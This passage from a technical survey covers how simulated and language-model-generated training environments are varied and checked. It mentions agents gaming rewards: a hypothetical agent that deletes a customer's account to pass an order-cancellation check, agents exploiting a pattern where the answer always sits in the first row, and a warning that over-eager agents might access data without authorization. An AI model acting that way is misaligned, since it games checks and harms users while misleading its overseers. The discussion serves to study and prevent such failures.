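4. Apply the editing operation where it should make no difference. *HiMix* (2026), which trains a detector of generated images partly on blends of real and generated ones, includes such a control. The team blended real images with each other and labeled the results "fake". False alarms on ordinary real images rose only from 1.13% to 1.41%, so the detector didn't seem to depend on marks of blending.

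5. Vary the share of generated images. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) warns that a classifier may learn signals of the source instead of the tumour, and that the risk grows with this share. If accuracy on real images starts to fall as the share rises, it is worth trying the two-stage method on the same images.

6. Measure worst-group accuracy on real images only. In Qraitem's experiment with evenly spread images, a test on generated images would have given 80.7% when the figure for real ones was 48.9%.

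The last check needs real examples of the rare combinations, which the designers lacked to begin with. Qraitem and colleagues made sure each group had at least ten validation images. In a group of ten, one mistake changes the group's accuracy by ten percentage points.

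## Can a language model choose what a simulator randomizes?

Varying a factor is easier in a simulator than in a photograph, which has to be edited. A program can make a simulated floor more slippery by changing one number. But someone still has to decide which numbers to vary and how far.

### Too narrow or too wide

People usually start from an estimate of each value and allow some variation around it. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) drew each value from an interval near the estimate. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplied the stiffness and damping of a robot's joints by random factors between 0.3 and 3.

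Suppose a walking robot trains only on floors with a friction coefficient between 0.9 and 1.1. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, may push off so hard that the robot slips on a polished floor with a coefficient of 0.4. If the range runs from 0 to 10, one policy has to handle everything from frictionless floors to extremely sticky ones, and training may fail altogether. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of this and widens the ranges gradually.

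Wide randomization ranges reduce a policy's performance less if the policy has memory, because a robot that remembers its last few steps can work out how slippery the floor is and adjust. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that a policy with memory can do well in the real world without training there. Under certain conditions, the gap between its return and that of the best possible policy grows roughly as √H over a task of H steps, while the worst possible gap grows as H.

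Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, treated the choice of ranges as a search problem. If φ describes the distribution of the simulator's settings, they looked for

φ* = argmax J_real(π_φ), where π_φ = argmax_π E[J_m(π)] for settings m drawn from p_φ.

The inner problem is ordinary training on randomized simulations. The outer problem is to find a good distribution by trying different ones and keeping those whose policies earn the most reward in the real environment. This search improved performance over the starting distribution by an average of 102% for a simulated hopping robot and 80% for a walking one.

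The "real" environment in these experiments was a second simulator. The starting point was also crude, with a variance of 1 for every parameter, whether a mass or a damping coefficient. The study therefore shows that the ranges matter a great deal, but not that a search chooses them better than a careful engineer would. On a physical robot, such a search would need many trials with policies that might break the robot. A language model might propose sensible ranges without any such trials.

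### How DrEureka works

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, gave GPT-4 this job, along with writing the reward. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several reward functions. A program trains a policy with each one and reports the results, and GPT-4 uses them to write better functions. The prompt also asks for safe, smooth movement. This step ends with the best reward function and an initial policy.
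2. A program tests the initial policy under changed physics. It changes one parameter at a time, leaves the others at their defaults, and records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.
3. GPT-4 receives the list of parameters with these tested ranges. It decides which parameters to randomize and how far, with a warning that more randomization makes the task harder to learn. It does this 16 times, and the team trains a new policy for each answer.

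The safety request in the first step was essential. Without it, the simulated robot ran faster but dragged three of its feet and a hip along the ground, and the real robot fell face-first at the starting line.

The table follows some of the parameters for a running robot through the second and third steps. The reasons paraphrase GPT-4's comments.

| Parameter | Values tried | Tested range | GPT-4's range | GPT-4's reason |
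|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 | Covers tiles, grass and dirt |
| Bounciness | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | Bouncing matters little in running |
| Shift in centre of mass | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 | Small imbalances |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | Imitates slight slopes |

The tests narrowed some ranges a hundredfold but did not narrow the range for friction. They also can't reveal bad combinations, because a robot that can handle a heavy load or weak motors alone may fail with both.

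### What GPT-4 added

The main test used a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, on a five-metre track with a target speed of 2 metres per second. With the reward and ranges that earlier researchers designed, the robot averaged 1.32 m/s. DrEureka's 16 policies averaged 1.66 m/s, and the best reached 1.83 m/s.

To separate the ranges from the reward, Ma and colleagues kept DrEureka's reward and changed only the source of the ranges.

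| Source of the ranges | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 |
| Earlier researchers | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
| The full tested ranges | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 |
| Random choices within the tested ranges | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4, with the tested ranges | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
| GPT-4, with parameter names only | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 |

The new reward alone barely changed the speed (1.32 to 1.35), so most of the gain came from randomization. That gain depended on the tests. When GPT-4 had only the parameters' names, 15 of the 16 policies moved so violently that the team scored them as zero. The results were just as poor when it received the untested search ranges. GPT-4 may have learned that friction matters for running, but it can't infer from that what scale a particular simulator uses for joint damping.

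With the tests, GPT-4's choices did much better than random ones and somewhat better than the full ranges. It is less clear how much physical knowledge this took. By simple arithmetic on the published example, 12 of GPT-4's 13 ranges are 40% to 67% as wide as the tested ones, and only gravity's is much narrower. A fixed rule that kept the middle half of each tested range might have done about as well, but the team didn't try one.

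Some of DrEureka's advantage over the earlier researchers may also come from parameters that people added. After consulting the simulator's documentation, Ma's team added to the list of parameters four joint properties that the earlier researchers hadn't randomized: stiffness, damping, friction and armature (extra inertia).

On a second task, a robot hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube. The earlier researchers' policy turned it 3.24 radians, while DrEureka's policies averaged 4.67 and the best reached 9.39. Comparing the best policy favors DrEureka, because the team picked it after testing all 16 on the real hand. DrEureka's policies also held the cube for only about 16 seconds on average, while the earlier researchers' policy never dropped it.

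The third task, balancing a four-legged robot on a yoga ball, had no earlier settings to copy. The robot stayed on for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory, where a leash limited its movement. Outdoors, it kept going for over four minutes. The simulator could represent the ball only as a rigid object. The researchers identified this gap themselves and told GPT-4 about it, explaining that the real ball was hollow, bouncy and deformable. GPT-4 responded with wide ranges for the ball's friction and bounciness.

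### EnvGen: filling in a form

*EnvGen* (Zala, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to configure Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, instead of a robot simulator. Crafter has 22 achievements. Some, such as collecting wood, take a few steps, while others, such as making an iron pickaxe, depend on a long chain of earlier ones. An agent that rarely gets as far as iron gets little practice using it.

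GPT-4 receives a description of the game, its rules and a blank JSON form for the environment's settings. The form covers the type of terrain, the rarity of coal, iron, diamonds and trees, and how many of each of 12 items the agent starts with. GPT-4 fills it in four times to make four environments. For example, one environment could start the agent with a stone pickaxe in mountains full of iron.

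The agent trains in these environments and then in the original game. A program measures the agent's success rate for each achievement and sends the results to GPT-4, which fills in new forms aimed at the agent's weak skills. The first set of forms is therefore open-loop, and later sets are closed-loop. After four rounds, the agent trains for another million steps in the original game.

The Crafter score is a geometric mean of the success rates, so it rewards progress on rare achievements. With the same total number of training steps, the score was 26.4% for the original game alone and 32.2% with EnvGen. Without feedback, when the agent kept the first four environments throughout, it was 29.9%, so feedback accounted for about 40% of the gain. Average reward was 12.6 with or without feedback, compared with 12.1 for the original game alone. On Heist, a maze game in which the agent opens locks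 to steal a gem, a single round raised the success rate from 25.9% to 37.7%, though results varied widely between runs.

Choosing the hardest environments worked badly. The team had the language model generate sets of 16 environments and trained the agent on the four in each set where it did worst. The agent scored 26.8%. As with images that a classifier gets wrong, an environment isn't useful for training just because it is hard.

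Zala and colleagues also measured how much GPT-4's knowledge contributed by replacing names such as "coal_rarity" with labels such as "parameter2". The score fell to 28.5%, so the names account for nearly two-thirds of EnvGen's gain over ordinary training. The quality of the model also mattered, although all these models are now old. With fixed environments, GPT-3.5 scored 21.5%, which was worse than using no generated environments.

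EnvGen tests its agent in the original game, so the results show that the agent learned its skills faster. They don't show whether it would cope with a changed game.

### A factor missing from the list stays fixed

In both methods, people wrote the list of settings and the language model chose values. Ma and colleagues' prompt allows GPT-4 to leave parameters out, but their three published examples randomize every parameter listed (13 for running, 10 for the cube and 16 for the ball). The people who wrote the list therefore decided almost entirely what to vary.

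EnvGen restricts the model further, because a program forces every answer into the range the game can handle. Zala and colleagues examined 109 generated environments and found none outside that range. This is good engineering, but it also prevents the model from creating unexpected environments.

Like Mehta and colleagues' search, methods that automatically widen the ranges as a policy improves can't go beyond the listed parameters (*Physical AI*, 2026). Chen and colleagues' proof also depends on the list, because it assumes that some combination of the simulator's settings matches the real world exactly. If the simulator doesn't model gear slip, no combination of settings can match a robot whose gears slip. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) lists slack in the gears, static friction and motor delays among the things that simulators often simplify or leave out.

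A parameter on the list can sometimes stand in for one that isn't. *Effective Parameters, Real Behavior* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues for setting parameters to values that reproduce real behaviour, even if they differ from the measured ones, because they can compensate for details the simulator omits. With the yoga ball, varying the bounciness may have made up for the missing softness. But *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that tuning parameters may fail when the physics is fundamentally wrong, as when a simulator treats soft bodies as rigid, and recommends learning a correction to the simulator instead.

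### Agents that add parameters

By 2026, coding agents could change the simulator itself. In *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), language models designed small robots to cross obstacles, using bricks, motors and printed parts. Fifteen designs succeeded in a simulator based on published data about the parts, but none crossed the real course in 44 attempts.

An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 then worked on the simulator. It requested measurements and found, for example, that a friction pin held 4.5 newton-millimetres, not the assumed 24.5. It also compared videos of the real robots with their simulations and added effects that the simulator lacked, including joints that peel apart, gears that slip and chains that skip. It kept a change only if the simulator then reproduced the filmed results and also matched a separate set of runs. Of the later designs that passed in the improved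 simulator, 66% crossed the real course.

After further failures on the two easier levels, the agent that had designed the robot could make small changes to its own copy of the simulator, including one new parameter per fix. The failed design had to fail in the changed simulator the same way it had on film. The agent could also give a range for any value it was unsure of, and its next design had to pass at least three of five simulations with values drawn from those ranges. The real-world success rate on these levels rose from 73% to 93%, but the increase includes the benefit of redesigning the robots, and the agents only sometimes changed the simulator.

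This does add new parameters and randomize them, but only to check designs. The robots follow fixed motor programs, so nobody trained a policy on the new variations.

*RoboSimStudio* (2026) describes a similar correction. After a robot failed to wipe a bar properly, a coding agent received a video and a description of the failure. The agent worked out that the simulation had wrongly fixed the bar's supports in place, and revised the simulation so that they could move.

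In both cases, the agent had evidence of a real failure. Without such evidence, an agent may not look for missing factors. *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that coding agents typically treat the simulator they receive as a complete specification of the task. It can also be hard to tell whether a robot has succeeded. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best of 13 automatic judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on this question, where guessing would give 0.5.

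Collecting real failures also takes a lot of work. Nehme and colleagues built 135 robots by hand, and assembly, repair and testing took an estimated 240 hours. The videos could show only what went wrong on their course. An indoor test, for example, would give the agent no reason to add rain, even if rain would make the wheels slip.

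## What can vary when the model writes the environment in code?

EnvGen's language model filled in a form, so it could make iron rarer but could not add a new ore. A language model that writes the environment as a program can add anything the program can express, including new objects, rules, rewards and goals. In CoinRun, for example, a form with fields for the number of obstacles and the length of the level would leave the coin at the right-hand end every time. A few lines of code could put the coin anywhere, add a worthless second coin, or reward the agent for something else, but only if the language model writes them.

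The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that writes the environment in code as the author of the world, not the world itself. A language model can instead act as the environment and make up each response as the agent acts. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 15,096 invented tasks, with a language model playing both the user and the tools. Such a simulator can respond to any action, but it may give different answers to the same request, so Lyu, Wang and colleagues include a list of each task's earlier requests and answers in the simulator's prompt. A program with a database doesn't need this list because the database stores changes, such as the cancellation of an order.

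How much can vary depends on how much of the program the language model writes. In DiCode, the model writes levels for an existing game, while in Agent World Model it writes almost the whole program.

### DiCode: new levels for an existing game

In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) built DiCode for Craftax, a harder relative of Crafter with several dungeon floors. Each level is a short Python program that sets up the starting world, changes some of the game's numerical settings and names a goal. One of the four levels that people wrote to start the process gives the player a wooden pickaxe, places five pieces of coal 4 to 8 tiles away and sets collecting coal as the goal.

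New levels come from old ones, as follows:

1. A program chooses a parent level that the agent completes at least half the time. If the parent already has offspring, the agent must be failing at all of them. The program favours levels with high learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest when p is 0.5.
2. Qwen3-235B, an openly available language model, reads a description of the parent and the agent's success rates, both there and in the original game. It then describes a new level, with instructions to make only one main change.
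3. The language model turns the description into code.
4. A program runs the code and lets the agent play briefly. It discards any level that crashes.
5. The agent trains on a mixture of new levels, older levels and the original game, which always gets 20% of the simulation.

About 60% of the programs pass the check in step 4. The team found that repairing the others wasn't worth it, so they request 12 levels for every 10 they need and fill any gaps with older levels.

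After two billion training steps, DiCode's agent had an average return of 48.55 on 1,024 game worlds that it hadn't trained on. The best baseline, ordinary training on the original game with the same kind of network, reached 41.59. DiCode's agent defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, and no baseline ever defeated one. Each method trained for the same number of steps, but DiCode took about 32 hours and ordinary training about 9. Nearly half of DiCode's time was spent compiling the new levels.

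Mitsides and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what mattered.

| Version of DiCode | Average return |
|---|---|
| Complete | 48.55 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Smaller language model (30 billion parameters) | 44.38 |
| New goals only, with the world and rules unchanged | 42.82 |
| No parent level or information about the agent | 41.12 |

Changing the world mattered much more than changing the goal. But the open-loop version in the last row, which could also change the world, did no better than ordinary training. Letting the language model write code therefore helped only when it had information about what the agent could and couldn't do.

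Although the language model writes the environment in code, it also can't change the game's logic, which the prompt describes as fixed. It can't make zombies fly, for example, but it can change how much damage monsters do, how fast the player gets hungry, or how many monsters the player must kill before moving to the next floor. People wrote the list of numbers it can change, and goals are combinations of achievements that the game already recognizes. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't invent new mechanics. The test worlds were also new arrangements of the same game, so they didn't test how the agent would cope with different rules.

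### Agent World Model: 1,000 applications

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, built Agent World Model for language agents that work by calling tools, such as a function that cancels an order. GPT-5 writes imitation websites and business applications for them to practise on:

1. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, GPT-5 invents further applications until there are 1,000. A filter keeps those whose users create and change records, which excludes news sites, for example.
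2. GPT-5 writes ten tasks for each application.
3. It designs a database that makes the tasks possible and fills it with sample records.
4. It writes the tools as a Python program. The average program has about 2,000 lines and 35 tools.
5. For each task, it writes code that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt.

A program runs the database, the sample records and the tools, and sends any error messages back to GPT-5 for up to five rounds of correction. More than 85% of these parts worked the first time. But the checks are lenient. A database passes if fewer than 10% of its tables fail, and the pipeline keeps the best attempt if five rounds aren't enough. The whole process costs about $57 per 100 environments.

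The table shows what the language model can change in each system.

| | DiCode | Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Any arrangement of the game's own objects | Any kind of record, such as orders or appointments |
| Rules | Listed numbers only | The code behind every tool |
| Goal | Any combination of the game's achievements | Ten written tasks per application |
| Reward | The game's rewards, plus a bonus for the goal | A check written for each task, which a judge interprets |

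Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open language model, on 526 of the environments. They then tested the trained models on three benchmarks they had not used to generate the environments. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls functions correctly, τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and MCP-Universe uses real online services. The table gives scores for the middle-sized model, which has 8 billion parameters.

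| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 53.83 | 26.44 | 6.70 |
| Same tasks and tools, with GPT-5 simulating the responses | 52.53 | 31.30 | 6.15 |
| EnvScaler | 36.83 | 39.39 | 5.59 |
| Agent World Model | 65.94 | 33.45 | 11.17 |

Agent World Model did better than the original model on all three benchmarks, and better than the simulated version of its own environments. The published MCP-Universe percentages fit a test of 179 tasks, so the gain there was only eight tasks, and only one for the smallest model.

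Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. Wang's team adapted the benchmarks so that agents reach every tool through two general commands, one to list the tools and one to call them, and the agents had trained with these same commands. On BFCLv3, the middle-sized model gained 26.7 points on the simplest tasks but only 1.1 on the hardest.

The gains also depended on how much of its history the agent saw during training. In the main experiments, it saw only the most recent part, as it would in use. When the smallest model trained in the same environments but saw its full history in both training and use, its scores barely improved. After training, its score rose from 54.92 to 55.35 on BFCLv3 and from 15.83 to 15.92 on τ²-bench, and stayed at 6.15 on MCP-Universe.

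### Do more environments help?

Writing environments in code has become common. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists nearly 50 representative systems that build environments from code or other explicit rules. Many turn existing material, such as software projects on GitHub, into environments. Others imitate real websites and games, and about ten, including Agent World Model, start with little or no existing material. One of these has a language model invent the rules of new two-player games.

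EnvScaler, also in the table above, turns existing collections of tasks into 191 environments. Its programs average about 660 lines and 19 tools. It clearly beat Agent World Model on τ²-bench with fewer environments, so the number of environments can't be the only thing that matters. Wang and colleagues suggest that EnvScaler's source tasks may overlap with τ²-bench, but they don't test this. All the EnvScaler scores here come from Wang and colleagues' experiments, not from EnvScaler's own team.

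Wang's team also trained their smallest model on 10, 100 and 526 environments. Its performance fell severely with 10, improved substantially with 100, and improved further with 526. This is encouraging, but each environment has at most ten tasks, so the number of tasks grew as well. A full training run uses about 6,100 tasks, counting repeats. With 10 environments, the agent would see each task at least 60 times on average, and that repetition alone could explain the poor result. Comparing training on 1,000 tasks from 100 environments with training on 1,000 tasks from 500 would separate the two effects. Results from three training sets for one small model are thin evidence, and Li and colleagues write that the field still needs to establish laws for how gains grow with the number of environments.

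### Measuring diversity

Nearly all the systems that Li and colleagues surveyed have some reported check that the environments work correctly, but only about a third have a reported measure of diversity. Li and colleagues call the study of diversity preliminary.

The usual method is to remove near-duplicates. A program converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares two embeddings x and y by their cosine similarity:

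similarity = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

The cosine similarity of two text embeddings is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and lower when the texts are less similar. Wang's team used a threshold of 0.85 to exclude new applications too similar to existing ones, and limited the number in each category. Even so, a random sample of 100 applications includes three pet-sitting services and two marketplaces for virtual goods.

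They then measured the diversity of the finished set. As the set grew, the average distance between embeddings stayed about the same and the number of topics kept rising. They also compared the code and found no duplicated functions, which is surprising for a thousand programs that follow the same template. On average, two environments had only 0.4% of their combined tool names in common, but "cancel_order" and "cancel_booking" count as different names even if the code behind them does the same thing.

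The choice of language model made little difference to diversity. The average distance was 0.34 for environments written by GPT-5, 0.31 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.35 for Qwen3.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that the diversity comes from their pipeline and not from the model. The measure could also mostly reflect the subject matter, which the pipeline controls, and miss patterns that the models share.

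### A thousand shops with the answer in the first row

Suppose GPT-5 writes 1,000 environments, including a shop, a clinic and a library. For each task, it writes the record the task needs and then adds others to fill out the table, so the right answer is always in the first row. None of these environments is distinguishing, in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, because an agent that always picks the first result would earn full reward in all of them. That agent would fail in a real shop, where the right order could be in any row.

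The diversity measures would not show this. Shops and clinics have different descriptions, so their embeddings are far apart. Wang's embeddings cover the description, the database structure and the list of tools, but not the sample records, so shuffling every row in every database would not change the score. Adding the records would hardly help, because the embeddings would mostly reflect that one table contains shoes and another contains patients.

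The distance between environments measures how much they differ overall, but removing a confound requires a particular factor to vary independently of the right answer. For example, a set of photos of 1,000 bird species would score well for diversity even if every photo was taken over water.

The first-row problem is hypothetical, and nobody has reported it in Agent World Model. But it is plausible, because one language model wrote all the databases following the same instructions, and any pattern it tends to produce could appear in all of them. Researchers can test for the problem by recording the right answer's position in each table, and can remove it by shuffling the rows.

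The instructions in Agent World Model hold some factors constant. The user is always logged in, each task contains all the details the agent needs, and the tools are always meant to be sufficient. An agent could therefore learn never to ask a question or check whether it has permission. Wang and colleagues warn that an over-eager agent might access data without authorization.

Lyu and colleagues varied two of these factors deliberately. They removed important details from the task and gave them only to the simulated user, so the agent must ask for them. They also gave each task forbidden actions, such as restarting the system while repairing a database, and an agent that takes one gets no reward. People chose both factors, and the language model filled in the details.

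### Wrong rewards and broken rules

A program that runs without crashing may still contain mistakes. Wang's team had two language models inspect 100 of their Agent World Model environments. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83%. The two models judged that these bugs made 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible to complete, respectively. For EnvScaler, they judged 57.1% and 46.8% of tasks impossible. Most of Agent World Model's bugs were ordinary programming errors, such as failing to handle an empty input.

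The agents never solved between 24% and 28% of the training tasks, depending on the model's size. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks are challenging, but many of the unsolved tasks may be impossible.

An impossible task wastes time but need not teach anything wrong. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task. If R is the reward for one attempt, R̄ the average over 16 attempts and σ their spread, the attempt counts as better or worse than usual according to

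A = (R − R̄) / σ.

If all 16 attempts fail with the same reward, the agent has nothing to learn from them. A bug that blocks the proper solution but leaves an improper one open is more dangerous. Suppose the tool for cancelling an order crashes, but deleting the customer's account also removes the order. If the check only tests whether the order is gone, deleting the account earns full reward, and the agent learns to do it.

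Wang's team tried to reduce such errors by having GPT-5 decide the reward from both a record of the agent's actions and the checking code's report of what changed in the database. In one case, an error misled an agent into creating a second copy of an event and adding a session to the copy. Every step seemed to succeed, so a judge that saw only the agent's actions could have accepted the result, but the database showed that the original event hadn't changed.

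Whether training helped depended on the reward. The smallest model scored 54.92 on BFCLv3 before training. It scored 51.92 after training with a judge that saw only the agent's actions, 55.66 with the checking code alone, and 64.50 with both.

The team tested the judge, GPT-5.1, by having it assess the same 100 attempts five times each. It gave inconsistent verdicts on 9.2% of them. The test measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a judge that always accepted a deleted account as a cancelled order would get a perfect score.

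Another part of the reward, which covers format, seems to have had a side effect. An agent that makes an invalid tool call gets −1 and the attempt ends. This greatly reduced badly formed calls, but the rules also penalize an agent that looks through the tools and then declines to use any. One category of BFCLv3 tests whether a model avoids unsuitable calls. The middle-sized model's score there fell from 76.42 to 70.80, and Wang and colleagues say the format reward is the likely cause. The scores of the other two sizes hardly changed, so the effect isn't certain. People wrote this rule and it applied in all the environments, so generating more environments would not have corrected it.

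DiCode had a different problem with rewards. Craftax rewards many easy achievements, such as collecting wood or eating, and agents in the new levels pursued these and ignored the goals. The language model then couldn't distinguish levels that were too hard from levels where the agent hadn't pursued the goal. DiCode added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in the original game. It also removed the reward for anything the level had already given the agent, such as a pickaxe.

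DiCode's rewards are harder to break than Agent World Model's because the game itself checks whether the agent has reached the goal. But if success in a level depends on chance, the agent will keep succeeding about half the time however long it trains. Learnability then stays near its maximum of 0.25, so DiCode keeps choosing the level even though the agent has nothing left to learn from it. Mitsides and colleagues suggest also measuring how fast the success rate changes, which would be zero for such a level.

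## Can a model's idea of what is interesting choose the next task?

*Learning progress*, which Mitsides and colleagues suggest adding to DiCode, is how fast an agent's success rate on a task is changing. It steers training away from tasks the agent has mastered and tasks it cannot yet do, because the success rate isn't changing on either. But it can't separate useful tasks from pointless ones. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that rearranges silverware. There is always another slightly different arrangement to learn, so the agent can make progress forever without learning anything worthwhile.

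When a hand-written formula rewards novelty, an agent can satisfy it with many solutions that differ only on the surface. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) describes two more failures. If the formula rewards visits to rarely seen states, the agent ends up visiting all states about equally often, and learning stagnates. If it rewards observations to which the agent's model assigns low probability, the agent can earn the reward through pure randomness, for example by rolling dice.

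Zhang's team used a language model instead of a formula to judge which tasks are interesting. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, and language models learn from that writing.

### How OMNI chooses tasks

OMNI applies the language model's judgement as a filter on top of learning progress:

1. A program regularly tests the agent on every task. If s is the agent's success rate and r is the rate that random actions achieve, it records (s − r) / (1 − r), so that luck counts as zero.
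2. It keeps two running averages of this number, p_recent and the slower-moving p_gradual.
3. It calculates LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (0.8p + 0.1). The function f magnifies changes at low success rates, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts about 13 times as much as a rise from 80% to 90%. Because of the absolute value, tasks that the agent is forgetting also score highly.
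4. The program puts the task with the highest success rate on a list of interesting tasks. The language model then decides which of the remaining tasks are boring for an agent that can do the listed ones. The program adds the most successful task that is still unclassified to the list and asks again, until it has classified every task.
5. Tasks with more learning progress get more training, but the program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.

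For example, once "collect wood" is on the list, the language model classifies "collect 2 wood" and "collect 10 wood" as boring. The next task on the list might then be "place table".

### OMNI's results

The main test used Crafter, the survival game from the EnvGen experiments, with the survival element removed. Zhang and colleagues counted 15 tasks as interesting, such as making an iron pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks that repeat the interesting ones, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 "extremely challenging" tasks at which the agent always fails. They used GPT-3 to judge which tasks were interesting.

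The second test used BabyAI, a grid of small rooms with doors, keys, balls and boxes. Its 1,364 tasks are sequences of up to five instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door. GPT-4 was the judge. The third test used a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR. GPT-4 proposed tasks three at a time instead of working from a list, and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them.

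The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned when its success rate reaches 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60% in the kitchen.

| How the program chose tasks | Crafter, interesting (of 15) | Crafter, interesting and boring (of 105) | BabyAI (of 1,364) | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

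OMNI's agent learned more of the boring Crafter tasks too, although it rarely trained on them. An agent that can collect one piece of wood can collect seven mostly by repeating what it did. The filter relies on this kind of carryover, because when a skill transfers to near copies of a task, training on the copies wastes time.

The kitchen result is harder to interpret because the advantage may come mainly from easier tasks. GPT-4 was asked for tasks that were learnable as well as interesting, while the other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks with up to ten steps, most of them too hard.

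In Crafter, GPT-3 also had help from its prompt, which included a worked example where "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" were boring after "collect wood". The main experiment therefore tested GPT-3 on a kind of boring task that the prompt had already illustrated. In another experiment, the team added compound tasks such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe" to the boring ones. OMNI's agent learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress alone.

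The compound tasks also revealed a weakness of embeddings, which Wang and colleagues used to measure the diversity of their environments. Zhang's team replaced the language model with a program that grouped tasks by the embeddings of their descriptions. The program did as well as GPT-3 when the boring tasks were simple repeats, but significantly worse with compounds. The embedding of "collect wood and stone" may be far from that of "collect wood", even though the compound task requires nothing new from an agent that can already collect both.

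To test the language model's judgements, the researchers wrote their own classification and trained agents with it. In the main Crafter and BabyAI tests, the results were nearly the same as OMNI's. This shows that the language model agreed with the researchers about these tasks, but not that it knows what people find interesting. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) makes the same criticism of exploring agents in general, because they take their idea of interestingness from a model and nobody compares it with what people actually select.

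### OMNI-EPIC: writing the environments too

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended the idea to environments written in code. The agent is a simulated R2D2 robot that can drive, turn and jump. The loop works as follows:

1. An archive stores every task the robot has learned or failed to learn, each as a description and a program. It starts with three descriptions.
2. The system picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves similar ones, five learned and five failed. Claude 3 Opus reads these and describes a new task that should be learnable and interesting.
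3. Claude writes the environment as Python code for an existing physics simulator, including the reward. If the code doesn't compile, Claude gets up to five attempts to fix it.
4. GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting.
5. The robot trains on the task for two million steps, starting from the policy for the most similar task it has learned.
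6. A separate piece of generated code checks whether the robot succeeded. If so, the task goes into the archive as a success. If not, the language model revises the environment, for example by making it easier, and the robot tries again. After a fixed number of attempts, the task goes into the archive as a failure.

Including past failures in the task writer's input helped. In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6. When the task writer was given only successes, it kept proposing tasks like those the robot had already failed, and the robot learned 7. With the request for learnable tasks removed from the prompt, the robot learned none. Each of these results seems to come from a single run. In a comparison with five repetitions, starting from an earlier policy raised the median share of tasks learned from 36.8% to 63.2%.

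To measure diversity, Faldor and colleagues converted each task's description and code into an embedding, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, laid a 50-by-50 grid over them and counted the occupied cells. OMNI-EPIC filled more cells than a version without the archive or a version without the interestingness requests and filter. The team reports the difference as statistically significant, but each method had only three runs. Two sets of three results can be ranked in only 20 ways, so OMNI-EPIC's three results would all be the highest by chance one time in 20. These runs included no robot training, because the program assumed that every task was solvable. In shorter runs with training, the differences were not always significant.

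The team's other measure counts tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, that the robot eventually solves, and that a language model rates as interesting. OMNI-EPIC scored higher than both alternatives. Its score was the same without the interestingness requirement, but this is partly circular, because a language model had already approved every task that reached training.

In the only test that involved people, fifty participants watched videos of the robot, read the task descriptions and judged whether it had succeeded. They agreed with the automatic check 72.7% of the time, which suggests that the archive's record of successes contains a fair number of errors. The study provides no evidence on whether people find the tasks interesting.

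### The moved coin looks like a dull copy

The filter tends to exclude the kind of variation that exposes a proxy goal. A CoinRun level with the coin moved is nearly identical to one the agent has mastered, with the same character, obstacles and instruction. Faldor and colleagues give "kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions" as an example of tasks that are learnable but not meaningful.

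That is a reasonable view if the robot has learned to aim at the goal. But if it has learned to kick in one direction, the tasks with slightly different positions are the only ones in the set that would reveal this. OMNI's results on repeated tasks depended on skills carrying over to near copies, which doesn't happen when the robot has learned a proxy goal.

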